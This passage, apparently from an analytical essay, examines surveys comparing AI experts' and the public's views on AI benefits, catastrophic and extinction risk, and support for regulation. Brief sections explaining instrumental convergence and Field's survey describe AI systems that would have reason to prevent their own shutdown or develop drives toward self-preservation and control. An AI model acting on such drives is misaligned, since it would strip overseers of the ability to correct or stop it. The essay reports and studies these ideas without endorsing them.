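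The differences between the experts' and the public's weights in the main analysis also explain essentially none of the average gap for AI in general, although Brauner and colleagues present them as a second source of disagreement. Applied to the public's average ratings of risk and benefit, the experts' equation predicts a value of −20, exactly what the public's own equation predicts. The experts' equation gives risk less weight but also starts from a lower value, so the total is the same.

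This gives some support to the idea that information would bring the groups together, since risk and benefit are at least partly matters of fact. But people's ratings also reflect how they feel about a technology. Those who dislike it tend to rate it as both dangerous and useless, which Brauner and colleagues suggest they do to keep their views consistent. Among the public, those who saw more risk in AI saw much less benefit in it (a correlation of −0.64). The link was weaker among the experts (−0.30), so more of them must have seen AI as both risky and useful. Experts may be better at judging the two separately, which would also make it easier for them to be hopeful about AI and still want it regulated.

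### Newer surveys of experts

Comparisons of experts and the public still rely on Pew's figures from 2024, although AI has changed a great deal since then. Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index relies on them. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) is the journal version of Brauner and colleagues' comparison, not a new survey.

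The closest thing to a repeat of Pew's survey comes from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. The panel also includes a sample of the public and some superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of the experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. That is almost the same as Pew's 56%, though the panel's experts include many more people from outside AI research.

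The public figure, 42%, is far above Pew's 17%. Many of the panel's public members had taken part in earlier forecasting research, so they may be unusually interested in AI. If so, the gap between experts and interested members of the public is only about 16 points. The higher figure probably doesn't mean that Americans have warmed to AI, since concern had been growing in the years before.

The same panel provides some of the best evidence that people can expect both more good and more harm from AI. Its experts were more optimistic than the public about AI's overall effect, but also thought a serious disaster much more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public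 estimated 35%.

Both forecasts make sense if the experts expect AI to become more powerful. The panel also predicted when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. While the survey was running, tests showed that Anthropic's Mythos model could already handle tasks of just over three hours at that success rate, double the record when the survey began a few weeks earlier. The public's forecast already looks far too slow and even the experts' looks cautious, so the experts were better informed, at least on this question.

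### Better information or personal interest

Experts might be less worried about AI because they understand it, because they stand to gain from it, or because enthusiasts are more likely to become experts. These explanations are compatible, and the surveys provide some evidence for each.

The experts' answers support the explanation that they are more optimistic because they are better informed, since they worried about some problems more than others. If they were just defending their field, they should play down all its faults, including the most embarrassing ones. Instead, they worried at least as much as the public about inaccurate information and bias, expected more job losses among truck drivers, and mostly distrusted AI companies. The superforecasters' answers also support this explanation. They joined the panel because of their record of accurate predictions, and few of them are likely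 to make their living from AI. Yet 70% of them expected AI to be good for the country, a higher share than among the experts. There are only about 60 superforecasters, and people who enjoy forecasting tournaments may like technology more than most, but professional interest is an unlikely explanation for their optimism.

The case for personal interest starts with the largest gap in Pew's survey, the 52 points between experts and the public in expecting to benefit from AI themselves. Across the groups that McClain and colleagues report, concern falls as this expectation rises, whether or not the people in them are experts:

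| Group | Expect to benefit personally | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the public | 18% | 55% |
| Men in the public | 31% | 46% |
| Asian adults in the public | 44% | 28% |
| Female experts | 64% | 24% |
| Male experts | 81% | 11% |

Asian adults in the general public are nearly as unconcerned as the female experts. The two questions overlap, because anyone who likes AI will tend to answer both positively, so the pattern doesn't prove that self-interest shapes people's feelings. Even if it does, those feelings needn't be biased. An AI researcher who expects to benefit is probably right, and so is a customer service worker who expects to lose out. If both are right, they can feel very differently about AI without either being misinformed, and teaching the worker how AI works would give her no reason to worry less.

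Selection is harder to rule out. The field attracts enthusiasts, and it may also have lost people who came to dislike it. Among Pew's experts, only 8% of those aged 45 or over were more concerned than excited, compared with 17% of those under 30. The older experts were more likely to feel both emotions equally, but they weren't more excited than the younger ones. In the general public, older people were more concerned than younger people. Experience may have reassured the older experts, but they are also the ones who stayed in the field and have the most secure careers.

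The definition of an expert can even reverse the result. In late 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University compared a national sample with a group of experts recruited on a different basis. Its invitations went to technology developers and business leaders, but also to policy leaders, researchers, analysts and activists. About 250 answered the multiple-choice questions. They were gloomier than the public about most of the effects AI might have by 2040:

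| Share expecting a mostly negative effect on | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 66% | 79% |
| Politics and elections | 51% | 67% |
| Basic human rights | 41% | 54% |
| Wealth inequality | 37% | 70% |
| Relationships with others | 46% | 46% |
| Employment opportunities | 55% | 43% |

An activist who studies surveillance may know as much about AI's effects on privacy as a machine learning researcher does, and more about its effects on human rights. Neither is a neutral expert whom the public would come to resemble if it were better informed. The same problem arises in research on earlier technologies. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which Siegrist and colleagues compared 375 laypeople with 46 nanotechnology experts and found that the two groups differed in values as well as knowledge.

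Jobs are the exception, as both Pew's experts and Elon University's were less worried about employment than the public was. In the German data, researchers thought it at least as likely as the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (57 against 46), which suggests that experts' lower concern doesn't come from expecting fewer jobs to disappear. On average, the researchers considered this outcome neither good nor bad (3), while the public saw it as clearly bad (−34). The researchers also thought that AI would create many jobs (16), which the public doubted (−31). If they are right about that, their lower concern is reasonable. But they also saw less risk than the public did in the statement that AI "threatens my professional future" (−13 against 15), and people who don't expect to lose their own jobs can accept mass job losses more easily.

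## How AI researchers rate the risk of catastrophe

Many AI experts are optimistic about AI but still see a real chance of disaster. Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to differ on how many. In one, half the researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more. In the other, only about 3% named that kind of risk as their main worry about AI.

### Asking for a probability

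AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the first survey in October 2023. Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". 2,778 people took part, 15% of those with a working email address.

Each respondent got one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. High-level machine intelligence meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter definition than Zhang and Dafoe's.

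| Question | Median answer | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances in general | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, because humans can't control AI | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 38% |

The median estimate was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI in general. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be the more likely outcome. But the inconsistency is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or higher. That share was 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control, so the difference between the two medians means little.

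Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### Asking for a worry

A team at University College London ran the second survey in June and July 2024 and reported the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. This group was broader than the first survey's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 7.6% started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, from 4% of the people invited.

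Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. The table gives the five largest categories, followed by four that overlap with catastrophic risk:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
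| Jobs | 7.1% |
| The public misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

The 3.4%, about 126 people, covers a narrower category than the first survey's question, because Grace and colleagues counted permanent disempowerment together with extinction, while the London team counted it separately. The London team also had a separate category for worries about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue what people want them to. The last four rows add up to 10.4%, about as much as malicious use. The true total must be somewhat lower, because one answer can count in several rows and some people worried about alignment have today's systems in mind. But "malicious use" could also include building a biological weapon with AI's help.

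In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, similarly warns that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Even on the broadest count, though, about nine in ten researchers named something else.

### Why both results can be true

A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century and is almost certain to flood the next election with fake videos. She would answer "5%" in the first survey and "misinformation" in the second. If every researcher agreed with her, the first survey would show that all of them see a serious risk of extinction, and the second would show that none of them consider it their biggest worry. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about the house, but most of them insure against it.

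People also answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, while a question that names a risk makes them consider one they may never have thought about. Someone with no real opinion can still type a number, and 5% is a natural choice for a person who thinks something is unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out.

The first survey offers a good test of this explanation, because Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh by the share choosing "extreme". So when asked about concern, the researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, had much the same priorities as the London sample.

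O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on the harms that already worry people instead of speculating about future ones. Their survey is good evidence about what concerns researchers, but it isn't enough on its own to support that advice. A 5% chance of extinction could justify a great deal of effort even if nobody ranked it as their top concern. The 5% median also doesn't show that extinction is AI researchers' main worry, although some headlines implied it was.

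### Objections to the 5% figure

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the first survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction.

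Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes. The three extinction questions don't require respondents to assume that such machines will exist, and their medians were as high or higher.

His point about careful analysis is harder to answer, and the survey team largely concedes it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, describes the numbers as rough estimates, not a reliable forecast. She thinks they are still worth having, because people used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even poor guesses can disprove that. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on how it will turn out.

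Another objection is that worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that only 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Its best point is that the median was also 5% among people who had given those effects little or no thought, who are unlikely to have joined the survey out of worry.

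That is a strong defence against the charge of bias, but if people who have hardly thought about extinction give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may not reflect much knowledge of AI. An experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, also suggests this. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the researchers showed them the odds of other rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike. AI Impacts argues, plausibly, that an AI researcher who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5, but few people are likely to have a settled estimate in mind.

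In the same study, Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, though neither group has a track record of forecasting extinctions.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who also received an invitation and didn't respond, suspects that busy senior people ignored it. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average person invited. Their lower response rate seems to have made little difference to the results, because 59% of those who did respond gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among respondents with 20 years or more in their field, so long experience goes with slightly less concern, if anything.

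### Public estimates of extinction risk

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of AI researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. If they are right, the public should rate extinction as much more likely than researchers do when both groups answer the same kind of question.

Polls from spring 2023, about six months before that survey, allow a rough comparison. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults that April and compared its results with a slightly earlier YouGov poll, which supplies the public figure in the first row:

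| Type of question | AI researchers | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| How likely, with no time limit | 47% gave extinction or similar a chance of 10% or more | 44% thought extinction somewhat or very likely |
| How likely, within a set time | 41% gave 10% or more within 100 years | 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years |
| One choice among many | 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry about AI | 4% chose AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction |

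The answers depend far more on the type of question than on which group is asked. Both groups' figures fall from over 40% in the first row to under 5% in the last. But the rows don't match well enough to show which group is more pessimistic. Most people probably mean more than a 10% chance by "somewhat likely", which would make the public more pessimistic in the first row. The German comparison of experts and the public suggests the same.

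People can also believe in a risk without worrying about it much. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72% of respondents worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When asked for the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, ten times as many as chose AI.

Researchers and the public agree even more closely about everyday harms. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 85% of Americans were concerned about deepfakes, almost exactly the share of researchers who thought false information deserved serious concern. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms from a British survey of the public, and the two groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. In another American poll from 2023, voters who had tried AI were less concerned than those who hadn't. Grace and colleagues point out that the researchers they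 surveyed, who know AI far better than either group of voters, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts used, the closest match in wording. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60% range and their average was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% among the researchers. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had improved a lot between the two surveys, but the main reason for the gap is surely that people who go to an event about AI and extinction are already worried about it.

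There is little sign that Americans in general have become more afraid of extinction. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In early 2026, 41% felt that way about technology of any kind.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Researchers can publish in machine learning without reading about catastrophic risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated whether experts who have read about it are more concerned. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

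Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were doctoral students in machine learning. Field also invited AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study, and they make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Those percentages are consistent with 86 people having given their occupation, so the safety group was only about eight people.

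Respondents rated their own knowledge of four terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals because these help with almost any goal. For example, a system that designs medicines and one that trades shares would both fail if someone shut them down, so both would have a reason to prevent a shutdown.

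| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI doing what people would want if they were wiser) | 8% | 77% |

Only 37% of respondents said they knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, a basic idea in AI safety. By comparison, only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Field's summary mistakenly gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as 21%.

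Field then asked how far people agreed with nine statements. The most widely accepted, with 77% agreeing (78% in the summary), was that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is a mild statement that many sceptics could accept. Since 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both.

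The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn AI off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The other cluster, the "uncontrollable agent" view, combines the beliefs that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters are groups of beliefs rather than people, and many experts may be somewhere between the two.

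People who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought humans can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI will be a tool without its own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. This smaller gap could easily be due to chance, because only about 20 people knew the term.

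Field found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety. Field describes the link as strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the differences in opinion.

A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of the correlation Field found. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.6 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, and knowledge made no difference among the others, the correlation between knowledge and agreement across the whole sample would still be between −0.15 and −0.2. Much of Field's result may therefore reflect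 the fact that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI.

### Which comes first, the reading or the worry

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But worry can also lead people to read the research, and knowing its vocabulary is an especially poor guide to which came first. People who hold a belief are more likely than others to know the terms associated with it, but learning those terms isn't usually what convinced them.

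Field's survey included a small experiment that could, in principle, separate the two. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; the computer scientist Bill Joy; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse, included for comparison. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected just a large effect. Reading one excerpt for a few minutes is also a poor test of how knowing a field affects concern.

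In the larger AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median chance of 9% to extinction or a similar outcome, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. That difference is no bigger than the one between researchers who took their first degree in Asia (10%) and those who took it in Europe or North America (5%). On the question with five outcomes, the median for an extremely bad one was 5% however much people had thought about it. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

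Some experts accept the arguments for AI risk without knowing their names. In Field's sample, 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. Learning the term would not give experts who already hold this view a new reason to worry.

The most concerned respondents knew more about AI safety than the others did, but slightly less about machine learning. Learning about AI safety might raise people's concern and learning about machine learning might lower it, but it's at least as plausible that people study whichever field fits what they already expect from AI.

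Expectations about AI could confound the relationship between reading about AI safety and worrying about AI. Someone who expects AI to match human abilities has reason both to worry and to read about safety, even if the reading doesn't affect how much they worry. In the London survey, 5% of researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who don't.

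The evidence that reading about AI safety affects concern is weak, though reading may well have an effect, since arguments sometimes change people's minds. Researchers who had hardly considered the question still gave median estimates of 5%, so people can see a risk without knowing about AI safety. Field's small group of safety researchers had already chosen to work on the problem when they were surveyed.

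### Employees of AI companies

The people who know most about the newest AI systems work for the companies that build them, and in July 2026 many of these employees signed a public statement of concern, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The version with 1,171 names includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines. A day after the statement was published, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories from companies including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August.

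The signatories think AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and see "a real risk" that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress at the frontier, but they don't ask for a slowdown now. They also give no probability of catastrophe, so an employee could sign whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

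Signing did not always mean defying an employer. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI supporting the letter's aim. This makes it harder to argue that people in the industry always play down its dangers to protect their jobs. But signing also took less courage than it would have at a company that opposed the letter, so a signature is weaker evidence of strong feeling.

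A letter like this can prove that at least as many informed people are concerned as signed it, which disproves any claim that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI. It can't establish what share of employees agree. The 1,324 signatories would be 13% of the companies' eligible employees if there were 10,000 in total, but under 3% if there were 50,000. Those who didn't sign may disagree, may not have seen the letter, or may dislike signing things.

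A long list of signatures can make a letter appear to represent the whole profession even when many researchers disagree with it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress than at present while 39% chose faster. If those shares held for all 2,778 respondents, and everyone signed the letter they agreed with, a letter for slowing down would have gathered about 970 names and a letter for speeding up about 1,080.

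Low response rates are a weakness of surveys too, but a less serious one. The invitation to the AI Impacts survey didn't mention risk, whereas people decided whether to sign the letter based on whether they agreed with it.

The letter also can't show that inside knowledge made anyone worry, though some signatories' comments suggest it did. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, writes that the speed of progress has repeatedly surprised her, even though she keeps updating her predictions. But frontier companies also attract people who already believed that AI would become very powerful, and many of them would have been worried when they joined.

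The surveys are better evidence for comparing industry with universities, and they show very little difference. In both groups, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, and about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Researchers in companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. All of these answers date from 2023 and 2024, when few respondents had seen AI do much of their research.

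## A factual quiz and support for regulation in seven countries

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* know far more about AI than most people, and they wanted a government to act. Among the general public, where differences in knowledge are much smaller, people who know more about AI are also more likely to want it regulated. The main evidence is Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey of at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US.

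Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 to 7, where 4 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 5 means "somewhat agree". The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. Most people already lean towards regulation, so the survey can mainly show whether better-informed people support it more strongly.

### The three questions

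The quiz came near the end of the survey:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which is an AI application? | Face recognition that unlocks a phone | Fuel-injected engine, USB stick, electric pencil sharpener |
| Which company is known for developing AI? | Anthropic | Maersk, Rio Tinto, Allianz |
| Which is a feared consequence of AI? | Deepfakes | Helium running out, worse handwriting, the Earth's magnetic poles reversing |

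People could also choose "I don't know". Lundgren and Tallberg counted someone as having high knowledge only if all three answers were correct. That put 3,274 people in the high group and 10,965 (77%) in the low group. The low group therefore includes people who got two answers right as well as people who got none.

Someone guessing every answer has only a 1 in 64 chance of passing, but people can pass without knowing much about AI. Anyone who knows that Maersk ships goods, Rio Tinto mines and Allianz sells insurance can work out the second answer. The first is almost obvious, because the survey's introduction to AI in policing, which everyone read before the quiz, mentions facial recognition. The question about Anthropic was therefore probably the one that most people got wrong. None of the questions is about how AI works, so the quiz is closer to a test of whether people follow news about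 AI and business.

### Two coefficients for the same gap

Lundgren and Tallberg ran two regressions, so the supplement to their study gives two figures for high knowledge, 0.257 and 0.515. The first regression predicts people's scores on the seven-point scale. People who passed the quiz scored on average 0.257 points higher than people who failed it but had the same country, sex, age, education, income, occupation, ideology, trust and perceived risk.

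The second regression predicts only whether people agree at all (a score of 5 or more). Its coefficients are log-odds. The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing, and a coefficient of 0.515 multiplies them by e^0.515, or about 1.67. For example, if 70% of people who fail the quiz agree, their odds are 70/30 = 2.33. Similar people who pass then have odds of 3.9, which means about 80% of them agree.

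| Groups compared | Points on the seven-point scale | Log-odds of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the quiz or failed it | 0.257 | 0.515 |
| See AI as more of a risk, or more of an opportunity | 0.634 | 0.528 |
| See AI as neither, or more of an opportunity | −0.212 | −0.702 |
| High or low education | 0.661 | 1.014 |
| High or low income | 0.623 | 0.940 |
| Aged 65 and over, or 18 to 34 | 0.601 | 0.820 |

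On the seven-point scale, people with a degree scored just 0.161 points higher than people with a middling education, and the gap between high and middle incomes was 0.231. Both gaps are smaller than the one for the quiz, though the income gap is only slightly smaller. Knowledge seems to matter much less than education or income when the low groups are included, but only about 8% of respondents had a low education, meaning they never got beyond lower secondary school.

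The quiz coefficient is still small. In standard deviations, it is 0.257 × 0.42 / 1.63, or about 0.07, where 0.42 is the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail score and 1.63 is that of support for regulation. Allum and colleagues found a similar average link, 0.08, between knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to it. But the people who passed the quiz were slightly more supportive of regulation. They should have been less supportive if people wanted AI regulated mainly because it was unfamiliar, as a simple deficit model might suggest.

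Ideology and trust in government made no clear difference in the seven countries. But Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 Germans and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The survey measured knowledge by asking people how well informed they felt. It also asked about a particular law, which probably brought out political differences that a general question about regulation does not.

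### Wanting rules without more fear

Informed people might want regulation because they see more danger. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). They grouped people by whether they leaned towards opportunity, chose the middle answer or leaned towards risk.

Holding perceived risk constant means comparing people within the same perceived-risk group. For example, two German women might have the same age, education, income and so on, and both see AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. If only one of them passes the quiz, the regression predicts that she will score about a quarter of a point higher on support for regulation. Their perceived-risk group can't explain this difference, because they are both in the same one.

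Someone who supports regulating AI may simply know of a problem that rules could fix. A person who has heard about deepfakes can want a law against them and still think AI will do more good than harm, as many of the experts in Pew's survey did. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also had the highest average support for regulating it.

The control for perceived risk is fairly crude, though. It groups people who answered 5 with people who answered 7, so informed people could still be more worried than others in their group. The question also measures the balance of risk and opportunity. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but undermine elections might choose the middle answer, and so might someone who expects it to change very little. Knowledge could therefore make people see both larger risks and larger opportunities without changing their answer.

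Controlling for perceived risk also removes any effect that knowledge has by changing whether people see AI as a risk, but that probably matters little. Seeing AI as a risk instead of an opportunity adds 0.634 points to support, so if learning about AI moved 10% of people from seeing a risk to seeing an opportunity, average support would fall by 0.063. Knowledge would have to move about 40% of people that way to cancel out the 0.257.

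### Why elites seem less interested in safety

Highly educated and well-paid people were more supportive of regulation than others, but they seemed to care less about making AI safe. The second finding comes from an experiment in the same survey, in which Lundgren and Tallberg showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which one they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether their purpose was people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

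Overall, proposals were 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen when their purpose was safety instead of innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect of safety was 8.5 percentage points smaller among the elites.

These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Both proposals in each pair were forms of regulation, so choosing innovation didn't mean choosing fewer rules. A hospital manager might agree strongly that AI requires regulation because she wants clear rules that let her hospital start using it. In the experiment, elites also preferred rules written by governments over rules written by technology firms more strongly than other people did, by 8.6 points, which may be another reason they scored high on the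 general question.

Much of the gap over safety may not be about elites at all. The comparison pools the seven countries, and the supplement doesn't mention any adjustment for the countries' different attitudes to safety. High education and high income were most common in the two countries where people cared least about safety relative to innovation:

| Country | Effect of safety instead of innovation (points) | High education | High income |
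|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 46% | 35% |
| India | 3 | 58% | 48% |
| Brazil | 9 | 33% | 28% |
| South Africa | 14 | 22% | 25% |
| United States | 17 | 41% | 13% |
| Germany | 21 | 25% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 43% | 14% |

Where people live could account for most of the 8.5-point gap that the study found between elites and others in the effect of safety. If education and income were unrelated within each country, China and India would supply about 61% of the elites but only 17% of the comparison group. If elites also had the same preferences as their compatriots, the effect of safety would be about 7.5 points among elites and 14.3 among the others, a gap of nearly 7 points. This calculation is rough because it ignores occupation and survey weights. By the same method, where people live accounts for less than one point of the 8.6-point gap for government authority, so that difference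 between elites and others is more likely to be real.

People who passed the quiz resembled the elites in only one of these respects. They preferred government authority more strongly than people who failed did, but they preferred safety over innovation about as strongly. Tested knowledge therefore seems related to whether people want AI regulated and by whom, but not to whether they put safety first.

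### Careless answers and unusual samples

Inattention could be a confounder, because people who don't read carefully may both fail the quiz and choose the middle of the scale when asked about regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg tested attention with a question that appeared to be about news sources but told people, partway through a long paragraph, to tick only radio and TikTok. Just 8,631 people, or 61%, did so. The example below uses the real numbers of attentive and inattentive people. The other figures are invented, but they fit the real number of people who passed the quiz and the real average for support:

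| | Attentive | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 8,631 | 5,608 |
| Passed the quiz | 2,994 (35%) | 280 (5%) |
| Average support, whether or not they passed | 5.53 | 4.89 |

Within each column, knowledge makes no difference. But nine in ten of the people who passed are attentive, compared with about half of those who failed, so those who passed average 5.48 and those who failed average 5.22. This gap of 0.26 is as large as the real coefficient. An average of 4.89 among inattentive people is enough to produce it, so they don't need to choose the middle answer every time.

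The real data contain signs that some people chose the middle answer whatever the question. People who gave the middle answer on risk were the least supportive of regulation, whereas they would fall between the optimists and the pessimists if support simply rose with perceived risk. Their odds of agreeing that AI requires regulation were half those of the optimists. Some of them must have had no opinion on either question, but others were probably careless. The regression puts these people in a separate group, which removes part of the problem. The invented example doesn't separate them, so it exaggerates how easily carelessness could produce the 0.257.

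Careless answering can create a link between the quiz and support for regulation because it affects both answers, and the published check on attentive respondents doesn't rule this out. Lundgren and Tallberg repeated the experiment's analysis with only the 8,631 people who passed the attention check, and the preferences became slightly stronger. This is reassuring about the experiment, where careless choices could weaken the measured preferences but not create them, because a computer assigned the features at random. A simple test of the quiz result would be to rerun its regression with only attentive people, but the supplement reports no such result.

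Differences between countries suggest that carelessness isn't the main reason for low support. South Africans were the most attentive, with 72% passing the check, but their average support for regulation was the second lowest. Indians, however, were both the least attentive and the least supportive.

The samples also include too few people with little schooling. The survey company Dynata recruits online, and this group made up only 3% of the British sample and 5% of the Indian one. Weighting corrects for this, but in India the most heavily weighted person counts about 60 times as much as the least. As a result, averages from the 2,060 Indian respondents are only about as precise as averages from 300 equally weighted people. The large difference between people with low and high education depends partly on the few respondents with little schooling. Weighting also can't represent people who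 are never online. They probably know less about AI than panel members do, so the share of the whole population who would fail the quiz is likely to be higher than 77%.

### Simulating an informed public

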